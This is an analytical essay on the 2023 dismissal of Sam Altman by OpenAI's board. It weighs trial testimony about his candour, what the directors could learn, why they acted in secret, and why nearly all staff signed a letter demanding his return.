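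Altman's answers at the trial were mostly general. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him in turn about each former colleague who had called him dishonest. Altman said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. In the exchange printed in *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, he conceded that he must have been untruthful at some time in his life. He denied lying to advance his business interests and said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. His lawyers then filed a brief complaining about a parade of unsubstantiated accusations, according to Tech Brew. The jurors never had to decide whether to believe him or his accusers, because they found that Musk had sued too late.

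### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lopatto and Field report that Toner testified she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company.

Zilis, who was also a director at the time, told the jury that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised inside OpenAI. She cannot have meant every director, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the board and helped to run the company. She is also a friendly witness for Musk, since she works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).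 But her account agrees with that of Toner, who had no such tie.

Toner complained that outside directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Taylor and Summers disputed how much this mattered, not whether it happened. They described ChatGPT as a research project, which is a fair answer to the charge that the launch was reckless but a weaker answer to Toner's complaint. Still, by her account the chief executive did not bother to tell his board about the launch, which is less serious than telling it something false.

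The OpenAI Startup Fund is a more awkward case for Altman. The $175 million fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI gave them engineering help. Toner testified that D'Angelo heard founders and investors at a dinner ask whether the fund was fair to OpenAI's own backers. He emailed the board to ask how it worked, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned it.

This troubled them because Altman counted as an independent director, even though he ran the company. OpenAI treated directors as independent if they had no financial interest in it. Toner said Altman had a financial stake in the fund and had not disclosed it.

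Altman told the jury that he had never received money from the fund. He had been general partner, the party that legally controls a fund, only temporarily. According to Lopatto and Field, he explained that giving the position to an executive who held OpenAI equity would have had adverse tax consequences.

If this is true, Toner was wrong to think that Altman stood to profit, or at least overstated it. But he was explaining why he held the fund, and the directors' complaint was that he had not told them about it. A sensible tax arrangement would have been easy to disclose. There is therefore a strong case that he failed to tell them, but only a weak one that he gained from it.

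Altman admitted at the trial that he also held an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by Y Combinator. Molo suggested that Altman had therefore misled the US Senate in 2023, when he testified that he had no equity. How misleading the testimony was depends partly on the size of the stake and on whether a listener would have taken "equity" to include it. McCauley did not list the stake among the reasons for the dismissal, so it bears more on Altman's general reliability than on the directors' decision.

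### What Altman said about safety reviews

False statements about safety would be more serious, because the charity existed to ensure that AI was developed safely and its directors had few other ways to check. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee that reviewed new features. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to the summary of Keach Hagey's reporting in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman's statement was a factor in his dismissal.

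This allegation fits the announcement best. Altman was speaking to the board about something it was supposed to oversee, and what he said was apparently wrong. He may have lied, or he may have assumed that two pending approvals had gone through. A board could object to either, since a chief executive ought to check that a safety review is complete before telling directors it is, but carelessness would not justify the word "lying".

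The Indian test is harder to judge. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. The breach may have been more Microsoft's fault than OpenAI's, since Microsoft ran the test. Altman's silence was a lack of candour only if he knew about the breach and had a chance to mention it, and McCauley's short answer in the deposition does not establish either.

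The claim about GPT-4 Turbo is better supported because Murati heard Altman's statement directly. She testified that he told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the internal body that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No." *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

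Documents support Murati's account. In his memo to the independent directors, Sutskever titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" and filled it with screenshots she had supplied. McCauley testified that the directors had seen screenshots to that effect. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, so his memo adds little to what Murati said, but her sworn account and screenshots are stronger than most of the other evidence against Altman.

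An innocent explanation is still possible. Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she was less able to know what Kwon had told Altman, who may have misunderstood him or turned a tentative opinion into a firm one. Altman also made the statement to Murati, not to the board. The directors still had reason to care, because they relied on the DSB to catch dangerous models, and a chief executive who could talk his staff out of using it could make it useless.

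Murati's testimony contradicts several accounts of this incident, which imply that OpenAI released the model without a review. Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman was for or against sending it there.

### What he told his executives

Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. One of his examples was an episode involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, in which he wrote that Altman had lied, undermined both Murati and Sutskever, and pitted Pachocki against Sutskever.

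In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what the lie had been. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". The lawyer asked whether he had perceived that as lying. Sutskever's own lawyer objected, and Sutskever never answered.

Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman had promised him, but he needed Pachocki or someone else to tell him what Altman had promised Pachocki. A manager can also make conflicting promises because he changes his mind or cannot bear to disappoint anyone. Pachocki resigned from OpenAI within hours of Altman's dismissal, so he evidently did not think the episode was a reason to want Altman gone.

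Murati described the same habit more broadly, saying her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid, truthful and honest with her by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always". She said yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had set executives against each other.

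She had raised some of this with Altman long before the crisis. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, she complained that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos. She asked him to bring his concerns directly to her because she did not want to hear them from others. Field quotes her writing that he often told her two seemingly conflicting things, that a team was failing and that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong.

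Most of this describes bad management, and Murati herself testified that her criticism was "completely management related". She also said that after Altman's return he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. A chief executive who does this will say a lot of untrue things without planning any particular deception, and the people around him may reasonably stop believing him.

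Another of Sutskever's examples fits this reading because it is a complaint about indecision. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever said in the deposition that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

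Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. On that evidence, the claim deserves no weight.

### Attempts to remove two directors

The rest of the case against Altman concerns his dealings with the board. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more active director after OpenAI showed the board GPT-4 in summer 2022. Over the following months, the directors discussed what kind of outside interest should disqualify someone from serving, and settled on close involvement with a company that trained its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI.

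In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that gave users access to models from OpenAI and its competitors, but Quora did not train such models. When Toner pointed out that this did not meet the agreed test, Brockman instead said that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

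Toner then spoke to Altman by phone, and he agreed to talk to D'Angelo about the communication problems before anyone went further. She later found out that he either never did or did so without trying to solve the problem. Altman had instead said that the only thing he disliked about Poe was its use of Anthropic's models. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to get rid of a director who had begun to supervise them.

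Toner was a party to the dispute, and she was guessing at their motives. A chief executive could honestly worry about a director whose company sold access to rival models, whatever test the board had agreed on. But if Altman promised to have a conversation but didn't, that was a small failure of candour towards a director, and it made the next failure look worse.

The next one concerned Toner. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper for her research centre about how companies and governments can show that they will keep their promises on AI. They compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman wanted Toner off the board. According to McCauley, he falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave.

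The claim that McCauley already favoured removing Toner mattered because removal probably took four votes. Sutskever testified that he discussed removing Toner with Altman and at least once expressed support for it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three votes between them, so Altman needed McCauley or D'Angelo. Anyone who believed that McCauley was in favour would have thought the matter nearly settled.

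McCauley knew best what she had and had not said, but she was a weaker witness to what Altman said about her, since he presumably said it to someone else. He may also have read too much into a polite or ambiguous remark of hers. But his statement described one director's opinion during an attempt to remove another, and if he invented it, he was directly manipulating the board.

Altman's wanting Toner to go was not dishonest in itself. Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks later, called her article a strange thing for her to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. Directors of most companies would agree with him. In Toner's defense, she owed her loyalty to the charity's mission, and a director of a charity may think public criticism of its business serves that mission. Altman was still entitled to argue that she should leave, as long as he did so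 truthfully.

Two further complaints are about power rather than candour. The directors had considered several AI safety researchers for the board, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet and contributed significantly to a deadlock, and said that he generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. She also testified that he suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while still expecting Hurd to return as a director. McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner told him it was very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner saw the suggestion as a sign that he had no regard for the board's independence. She may have been right, but he had raised it with the directors, so they were able to stop it.

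### How well the allegations hold up

The table separates statements made to the board, or kept from it, from statements made to executives.

| Allegation | Whom Altman misled, if true | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch | Directors | Toner and Zilis under oath; OpenAI contests only its importance | Well supported |
| He did not disclose that he controlled the Startup Fund | Directors | Toner under oath; Altman admits holding the role | Well supported |
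| He profited from the fund | Directors | Toner's understanding; Altman denies it under oath | Disputed |
| He said a committee had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | Directors | Hagey's reporting; McCauley under oath | Fairly well supported, but his intent is unclear |
| He concealed the Indian test | Directors | Hagey's reporting; McCauley under oath | Disputed, because he may not have known of the breach |
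| He misreported McCauley's view of Toner | A director | McCauley under oath | Fairly well supported |
| He said lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati | Murati under oath, with screenshots | Well supported, but his intent is unclear |
| He gave Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting assurances | Two senior researchers | Sutskever under oath | Disputed as an example of lying |
| He released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | The board and the public | An assumption by Musk's lawyer, which Murati contradicts | Unsupported |
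| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar conduct | Not applicable | Third-hand report in Sutskever's memo | Unsupported |

The evidence supports the directors' phrase, "not consistently candid", better than it supports Sutskever's "consistent pattern of lying". Altman probably left the outside directors uninformed about important matters more than once, and he probably told at least one of them something false. The evidence that he intended to deceive them is much weaker. Farrow and Marantz were careful on this point in *The New Yorker*, describing the memos by Sutskever and Amodei as an accumulation of "alleged" deceptions and manipulations, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman did not help his case when they interviewed him. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, a blog post about their article,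 remarks that he seemed unable to remember much of what others accused him of.

Six incidents are harder to explain as misunderstandings than one, but the number matters less when the incidents share a source. Most of the material in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so the memo and her testimony are largely the same evidence. However, the directors knew about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and the attempt to remove D'Angelo from their own experience, and those incidents support the same conclusion as the ones Murati reported.

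### Other motives for the dismissal

Even if the allegations are true, the directors may have acted for other reasons. Nadella suspected jealousy, and some evidence suggests rivalry among executives. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the departures of 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he had discussed the removal with Murati "for a long time". He also believed that Altman had undermined him in the dispute over Pachocki.

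So Sutskever was not a neutral reporter of Altman's faults, but he had little to gain from the dismissal. The directors made Murati, not him, interim chief executive, and a crisis could damage his large financial interest in OpenAI. Heath puts it at about $4 billion in vested equity, based on a text in which Lightcap estimated the cost of buying out employees with and without Sutskever's holding. Murati does not seem to have been scheming against Altman either. She wanted him to remain chief executive, pressed the directors to justify removing him and was soon working for his return.

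Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo from the board in April and Toner in October. The directors said these attempts were a reason they stopped trusting him, which seems more likely than that they dismissed him to protect their seats. The three independent directors could probably have kept Toner on the board without dismissing Altman, by refusing to sign her removal. Still, D'Angelo and Toner both signed the dismissal in November, and anyone in their position might find it hard to separate the company's interests from their own.

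OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another motive when she questioned Sutskever about Toner's links to Anthropic. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and Dario's sister. Toner's paper had praised Anthropic, and Sutskever recalled her as the director most supportive of the merger with Anthropic that the board discussed after the dismissal. These facts might raise doubts about her judgement, but they do not explain why Sutskever signed, since he opposed the merger. Apart from the merger proposal, he had heard only speculation that Anthropic approached any director during November.

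The rumour during the crisis that a research breakthrough called Q* had frightened the directors into acting can be set aside. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported, and McCauley's six incidents do not include any discovery. Three of the six involve safety reviews, but the complaint in each was about what Altman had said or left out. The directors could distrust his reports on safety without believing that OpenAI had built something dangerous.

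### How much dishonesty is enough

The board could remove an officer without cause, so the directors had to decide whether they could still do their job with Altman as chief executive, and did not have to prove that he had lied. Schizer thought that a nonprofit board in this position should set a high standard. He told the jury that if Altman had failed to give the board complete and reliable information, that was unacceptable. He also said that safety was so central to OpenAI's mission that the board should not tolerate false claims about it.

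Schizer's opinion rested on Molo's hypothetical about a model released without a safety review. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement about it but contradicts the claim that it was released without a review. A weaker version of Schizer's conclusion still holds, which is that a board may refuse to accept false statements about safety procedures even when someone else makes sure the procedures are followed. Dismissal is easier to justify, though, when a model has been released without a review.

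On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson stressed that Schizer did not understand AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property, according to the Mendocino Voice. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities were. He had never been an expert witness before, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case.

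In his main argument, Jackson pointed out that the charity's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the charity could have had more if the board had done its job. The exchange may have weakened Schizer's criticism of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft, but it had little bearing on his view of what a board should do about a chief executive who misinforms it.

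The harder objection is that the directors had milder options. With the same four signatures, they could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board, kept Altman as chief executive, and appointed new directors to watch him more closely. They could also have given him a formal warning. Toner's account suggests they might have expected little from a warning, because she believed he had already broken an agreement about D'Angelo and helped to stall the search for new directors. But removing him from the board would have ended the deadlock over new directors without his consent.

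Murati's position shows how two people could agree on the facts but disagree about dismissing Altman. She had the best first-hand evidence that he had said something false, and she still wanted him to stay. As chief technology officer, when she doubted a statement, she could ask Kwon and send the model for review. McCauley and Toner, who did not work at OpenAI, often had no way of knowing when a statement needed checking.

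## What the directors could find out

Outside directors see a company a few times a year, usually at board meetings. The chief executive normally sets the agenda, his staff write the board papers, and the people who could contradict him work for him. Directors may ask for any document, but they first have to suspect that it is worth requesting.

Toner and McCauley were somewhat out of touch with the company, as most outside directors are, yet the charity's control of the business depended on them. Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that he had not dealt with either of them often in 2023 before he raised his concerns about Altman with Toner. He said he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and he did not think Toner came to every meeting in person. OpenAI's lawyer presumably asked about this to make the directors look out of touch.

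Altman largely decided what the directors were told. In a 2024 interview he defended his handling of ChatGPT's launch by saying that OpenAI had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical blog post that quotes him, finds no clear misconduct, because nobody has shown that the board had asked to hear about such launches. That is fair, but it also means that Altman was deciding which launches the directors needed to know about.

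The directors could not check for themselves whether a model was safe. Lopatto and Field report that Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She also testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors could only ask whether the company had followed its own procedures, and they mostly had to ask Altman. Toner said on the podcast that his inaccurate answers made it "basically impossible" to know how well those procedures worked.

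She once asked for the documentation on the GPT-4 approvals and found that Altman was wrong about them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. So the directors could establish the facts when they knew which documents to request, but they learned about the Startup Fund only because D'Angelo happened to go to a dinner.

Staff were the other possible source of information, and Murati had a lot to tell the directors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* summarises Keach Hagey's reporting that Murati complained about Altman's management, and that he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If Hagey's account is right, the fact that he stopped at that point suggests he was doing more than trying to settle a quarrel.

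### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their first example is a board and its management.

In the model, a board and an executive must choose among several projects that look alike at first. Some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be foolish. Each side can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability *E*, and the executive with probability *e*. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it likes best, whatever the executive recommends. If only the executive succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and the board approves it, because it would probably do worse by choosing for itself. If neither succeeds, they do nothing.

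The executive therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, the chance that the board is uninformed and he is not.

| | Board decides | Executive decides | Nobody knows enough to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| *E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the executive makes 81% of the decisions even though the board is allowed to overrule him at any time. If the board learns the facts half the time, his share falls to 45% under the same bylaws.

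The second row is slightly too favourable to the board, because it assumes that the executive works just as hard under closer supervision. In the full model, he keeps looking for information until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit to him, which is (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is the value to him of getting his favourite project. Raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts that benefit from 0.9*b* to 0.5*b*, so he learns less. For Aghion and Tirole, this is the main drawback of control and a reason for a board to leave a good executive alone.

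A board gains more from being informed when it trusts the chief executive less. Its gain is (1 − *αe*)*B*, where *B* is the value to it of its own favourite project and *α* is the fraction of that value it can expect when the executive gets his way. With *e* at 0.9, a board that trusts him and puts *α* at 0.9 gains only 0.19*B*. If its trust falls and it puts *α* at 0.3, the gain is 0.73*B*, almost four times as much. On this reasoning, directors start asking questions when they stop trusting the chief executive, which may be long after they should have started.

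Aghion and Tirole also explain why an executive who isn't especially dishonest might keep information from the board. He benefits from a better-informed board only if he expects the board's choice to give him a fraction of his own best outcome greater than *e*. If *e* is 0.9, he must expect more than 90% of what he wants. If he and the directors want noticeably different things, he does better by telling them less.

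The model's most important omission is an executive who lies. Aghion and Tirole assume that he either gives the board facts it can verify immediately and without effort, or makes a suggestion that everybody knows is only a suggestion. If he has learned nothing, he admits it, so nobody can make an uninformed board believe that it is informed. At OpenAI, directors who had heard that three features had passed a safety review would have thought they knew the facts and had no reason to look further. A false report is therefore worse than silence, and only what a board can learn independently of the executive should count towards *E*.

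The basic model also assumes that the executive's favourite project never harms the board. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole drop this assumption and find that an uninformed board still has some power, because it can refuse approval until the executive produces evidence that his project is not harmful. Toner's request for the approval documents was a step in this direction. A board that made such requests before each release would depend much less on the chief executive's word.

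None of this helps much when the decision is about the executive himself. He will not recommend his own dismissal or supply the evidence for it, so the directors need another source of information.

### The making of the memo

The directors' informant was Sutskever. Toner testified that the process began when he contacted her side of the board with serious concerns about Altman. The directors were not sure they could trust Sutskever, because he worked for Altman and had supported removing Toner at some point that autumn. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, citing Hagey's book, reports that they later told him they had worried he was a spy sent to test their loyalty.

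After several conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He remembered being asked whether he had screenshots, most likely by D'Angelo but possibly by all three. He got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. They included her written review of Altman and, he thought, a text exchange between Altman and Brockman. Some of the images were photographs taken with a phone, apparently to keep them off company devices.

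Reuters reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence, which would have left ample time to check it. In his deposition, however, he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

The result was Sutskever's 52-page memo about Altman and a similar document about Brockman. Sutskever sent both as disappearing emails in Gmail because he was afraid they would leak. Asked what a leak would have led to, he said only that it was "a generalized concern". He said he had not sent Altman the memo because, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

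The email protected Sutskever and Murati, but it was an odd way to deliver evidence for such a major decision. Unless the directors made copies, they would soon have had nothing to reread, compare with other records or show to an outside lawyer.

The directors relied on conversations with executives as well as the memo. Toner said in 2024 that two executives, presumably Sutskever and Murati, had spoken to the board directly about their experiences and supplied evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations" (Lawler (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*). According to Field, Toner later testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Murati was a first-hand witness to anything Altman had said to her, but she could give only a second-hand account of what she had heard from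 others.

The directors also saw some of Altman's conduct firsthand. When he lobbied them one at a time about Toner's seat, several directors compared what he had told them and concluded that he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. They could check his claims without help from management. McCauley, for example, could say at once whether she had made the remark he attributed to her. By then, in late October, the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him.

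### What Sutskever had not checked

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever page by page, asking where each claim came from. He usually named Murati. He had written, for instance, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman from an earlier job, a claim he had heard from Murati and had not checked with Brockman. When Eddy asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

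The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, among them Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, who both worked on research at OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on this suggestion and had not discussed it with the other directors. The memo also named Peter Welinder, a product executive, as a witness, but as far as Sutskever knew, no director spoke to Welinder. A section called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" described meetings between Altman and Murati that Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had attended. Yoon could have said whether the meetings were retaliation, but Sutskever never asked her.

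He also did not ask Kwon about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had, but a director reading the memo would still have wanted to hear from Kwon directly.

Sutskever accepted most of the criticism. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

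He had financial reasons to favor OpenAI. He thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, and Reuters reports that he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion at the trial. But these admissions reflect badly on his own work, and he did not withdraw the charge of lying. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. The other directors might also have made inquiries he never heard about, so his testimony is limited evidence of what they did.

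Toner's testimony suggests that the directors made few inquiries. According to Lopatto and Field, she acknowledged that the directors had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to tell their side, had not pulled either man's personnel file, and had not sought input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer. WilmerHale later found that the board had acted without a full inquiry.

The gaps in the directors' information were most serious for the claims about management. McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice). Two or three unhappy executives can describe a culture accurately, but they can also mistake their own conflicts with the chief executive for a company-wide problem, and a dozen interviews would have helped the directors tell which was happening.

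### Why the directors kept it secret

Toner has explained the secrecy much as Sutskever did. She said it was clear to all of them that if Altman had "any inkling" of what they were considering, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board and keep them from reaching a vote.

This was a reasonable fear. Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo and Toner, and because the directors needed all four signatures to dismiss him, he had to win over only one of them. Sutskever was the obvious person to approach, and he did change sides within three days of the dismissal.

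Checking the memo properly would have meant talking to six people who worked for Altman: McGrew, Ryder, Welinder, Yoon, Kwon and Lightcap, the source of the story about Y Combinator. If each had a one-in-ten chance of letting something slip (an invented figure), the chance that all six kept quiet would be 0.9^6, or about 53%, leaving a chance of about 47% that Altman would find out. A board might have cut the risk by starting with the two or three most important witnesses. Still, the risk of a leak explains why directors who insisted on secrecy checked so little.

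An established annual review of the chief executive would have made it easier for the directors to question senior staff. Many boards hold one and interview senior staff as part of it, often through an outside firm. Because the interviews happen every year, nobody needs to explain them. OpenAI's directors could have started such reviews in 2021 or 2022, whereas starting one in October 2023 would almost certainly have made Altman suspicious. Even with the earlier start, Murati's experience with human resources suggests that executives might not have felt free to answer.

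Once they had the four signatures, the directors could also have investigated openly. They could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board and put Altman on leave as chief executive while they hired a law firm, called the witnesses in the memo and asked Altman to respond. Three of the four remaining directors could presumably then have voted to dismiss him at a meeting, so Sutskever alone could no longer have blocked it.

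The danger that Altman would win over a director justified secrecy up to 16 November, but not the decision to finish everything that night. After that, the directors had to fear pressure from staff and investors rather than a lost vote. Suspending Altman might have set off the same revolt as dismissing him, but the directors could at least have said they were still finding out the facts.

Toner's account suggests another reason why the directors did not wait to hear from Altman. She said that in any individual case he "could always come up with some kind of innocuous sounding explanation", and that after years of this all four directors had stopped believing him. If they were right about him, a hearing would only have produced more such explanations. But he would also have had innocuous explanations if he had done nothing wrong, and the directors could have checked them against what Kwon,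 Yoon and the others remembered.

In a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he said, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean that he lied to people and was not going to stop. Altman later said that he did not remember the exchange, and that he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. If the directors had raised the charge before they voted, with a lawyer taking notes, they could have asked him what he meant.

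## Why the staff sided with Altman

The directors did not show their evidence to Altman before they voted or to the staff afterwards. By Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees knew that the board accused Altman of a lack of candour, that Lightcap had ruled out malfeasance, and that the company was on its third chief executive since Friday morning. Nearly all of them then signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

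### The letter and the count

The signers called on the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and on every director to resign, and they suggested new directors. In the extract printed by Personnel Today, they called the directors "incapable of overseeing" OpenAI. They said the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

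Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft unit that Altman and Brockman were to run. Nobody gave up a job by signing, and Gulf News' *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed* quotes the signers' statement that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone.

About 500 people had signed the letter when it became public that Monday (505, according to the journalist Kara Swisher). Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 signatures by the afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770 staff, or 97%, by the end of the day. Field gives a total of more than 750 "within days".

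The figures differ mostly because reporters counted at different hours. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725" on the Tuesday, presumably from an earlier copy. Swisher also took the workforce to be 700, which made her 505 signatures 72% of the staff instead of 66%. The Associated Press (2023) had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The 747 figure is probably right to within a few names.

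### Loyalty, money and a missing explanation

Many employees plainly liked Altman. He had told an interviewer that he still approved every hire, and over the weekend many of them posted hearts online to support his return. Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor resigned on the Friday night, before Microsoft had announced any jobs, and dozens more reportedly said on Sunday, after hearing about Shear, that they were quitting. Resigning meant giving up a job, so these resignations are better evidence of loyalty than the hearts or the letter, although people who left early may have expected Altman to start a new company and hire them.

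Others thought OpenAI was about to collapse. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". This belief could easily be self-fulfilling, because each new signature made a mass departure look more likely and gave the next person more reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture-capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy their interests at an $86 billion valuation, in a tender due to close in early December. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go through only if Altman returned. Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday after the dismissal that the money had not yet been wired and that the deal was "as good as dead" without him.

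Staff had few other chances to sell. OpenAI later told them it would try to hold a tender about once a year, depending on company and market conditions (CNBC, 2024). A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary that usually started at $300,000, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider article based on staff interviews. On those figures, more than 60% of an employee's pay depended on OpenAI's value and on getting a chance to sell.

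Moving to Microsoft would also have cost the staff the tender offer, so although the threat was worth making, they had little reason to carry it out. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays the same interviews, in which employees described Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. A former employee called the plan to go there "sort of a bluff". Another person said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. These accounts come from a few anonymous people who spoke after they had won, so they can't represent all 747 signers, but they are evidence that at least some people signed without thinking especially well of Altman.

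The directors strengthened all these motives by saying so little. Reid Hoffman, the former director, was an OpenAI investor and sat on Microsoft's board. He called around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found nothing. If he could not learn the reason, an ordinary engineer had little chance. Many employees must have concluded that there was no good reason, which was a sensible guess given what they had been told.

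Some employees who hesitated to sign also received pleading calls and messages from colleagues, and Best of AI reports that many felt pressured. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an obvious interest in discounting the letter, but her claim is plausible. By Monday night only about 23 people had not signed, some of them probably because they were on leave, and anyone with the letter and a staff directory could have identified them.

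### Altman's campaign to return

Altman flew back to San Francisco the day the board fired him and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house. Members of his executive team camped in the hallways, and lawyers worked in a home office beside his bedroom. The investor Ron Conway, Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky and the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane joined by phone and video, sometimes for hours a day. Altman later said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Josh Kushner, who founded Thrive, said "We just immediately went to war" when describing his own response to the dismissal.

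Lehane pressed Altman to campaign hard on social media. He has insisted that the dismissal was a coup by "effective altruists", followers of a movement that tries to do the most good and had come to see AI as a threat to human survival. Chesky kept in touch with Swisher and passed criticism of the board to her. Because the directors said almost nothing, most of the explanations that employees read came from Altman's side.

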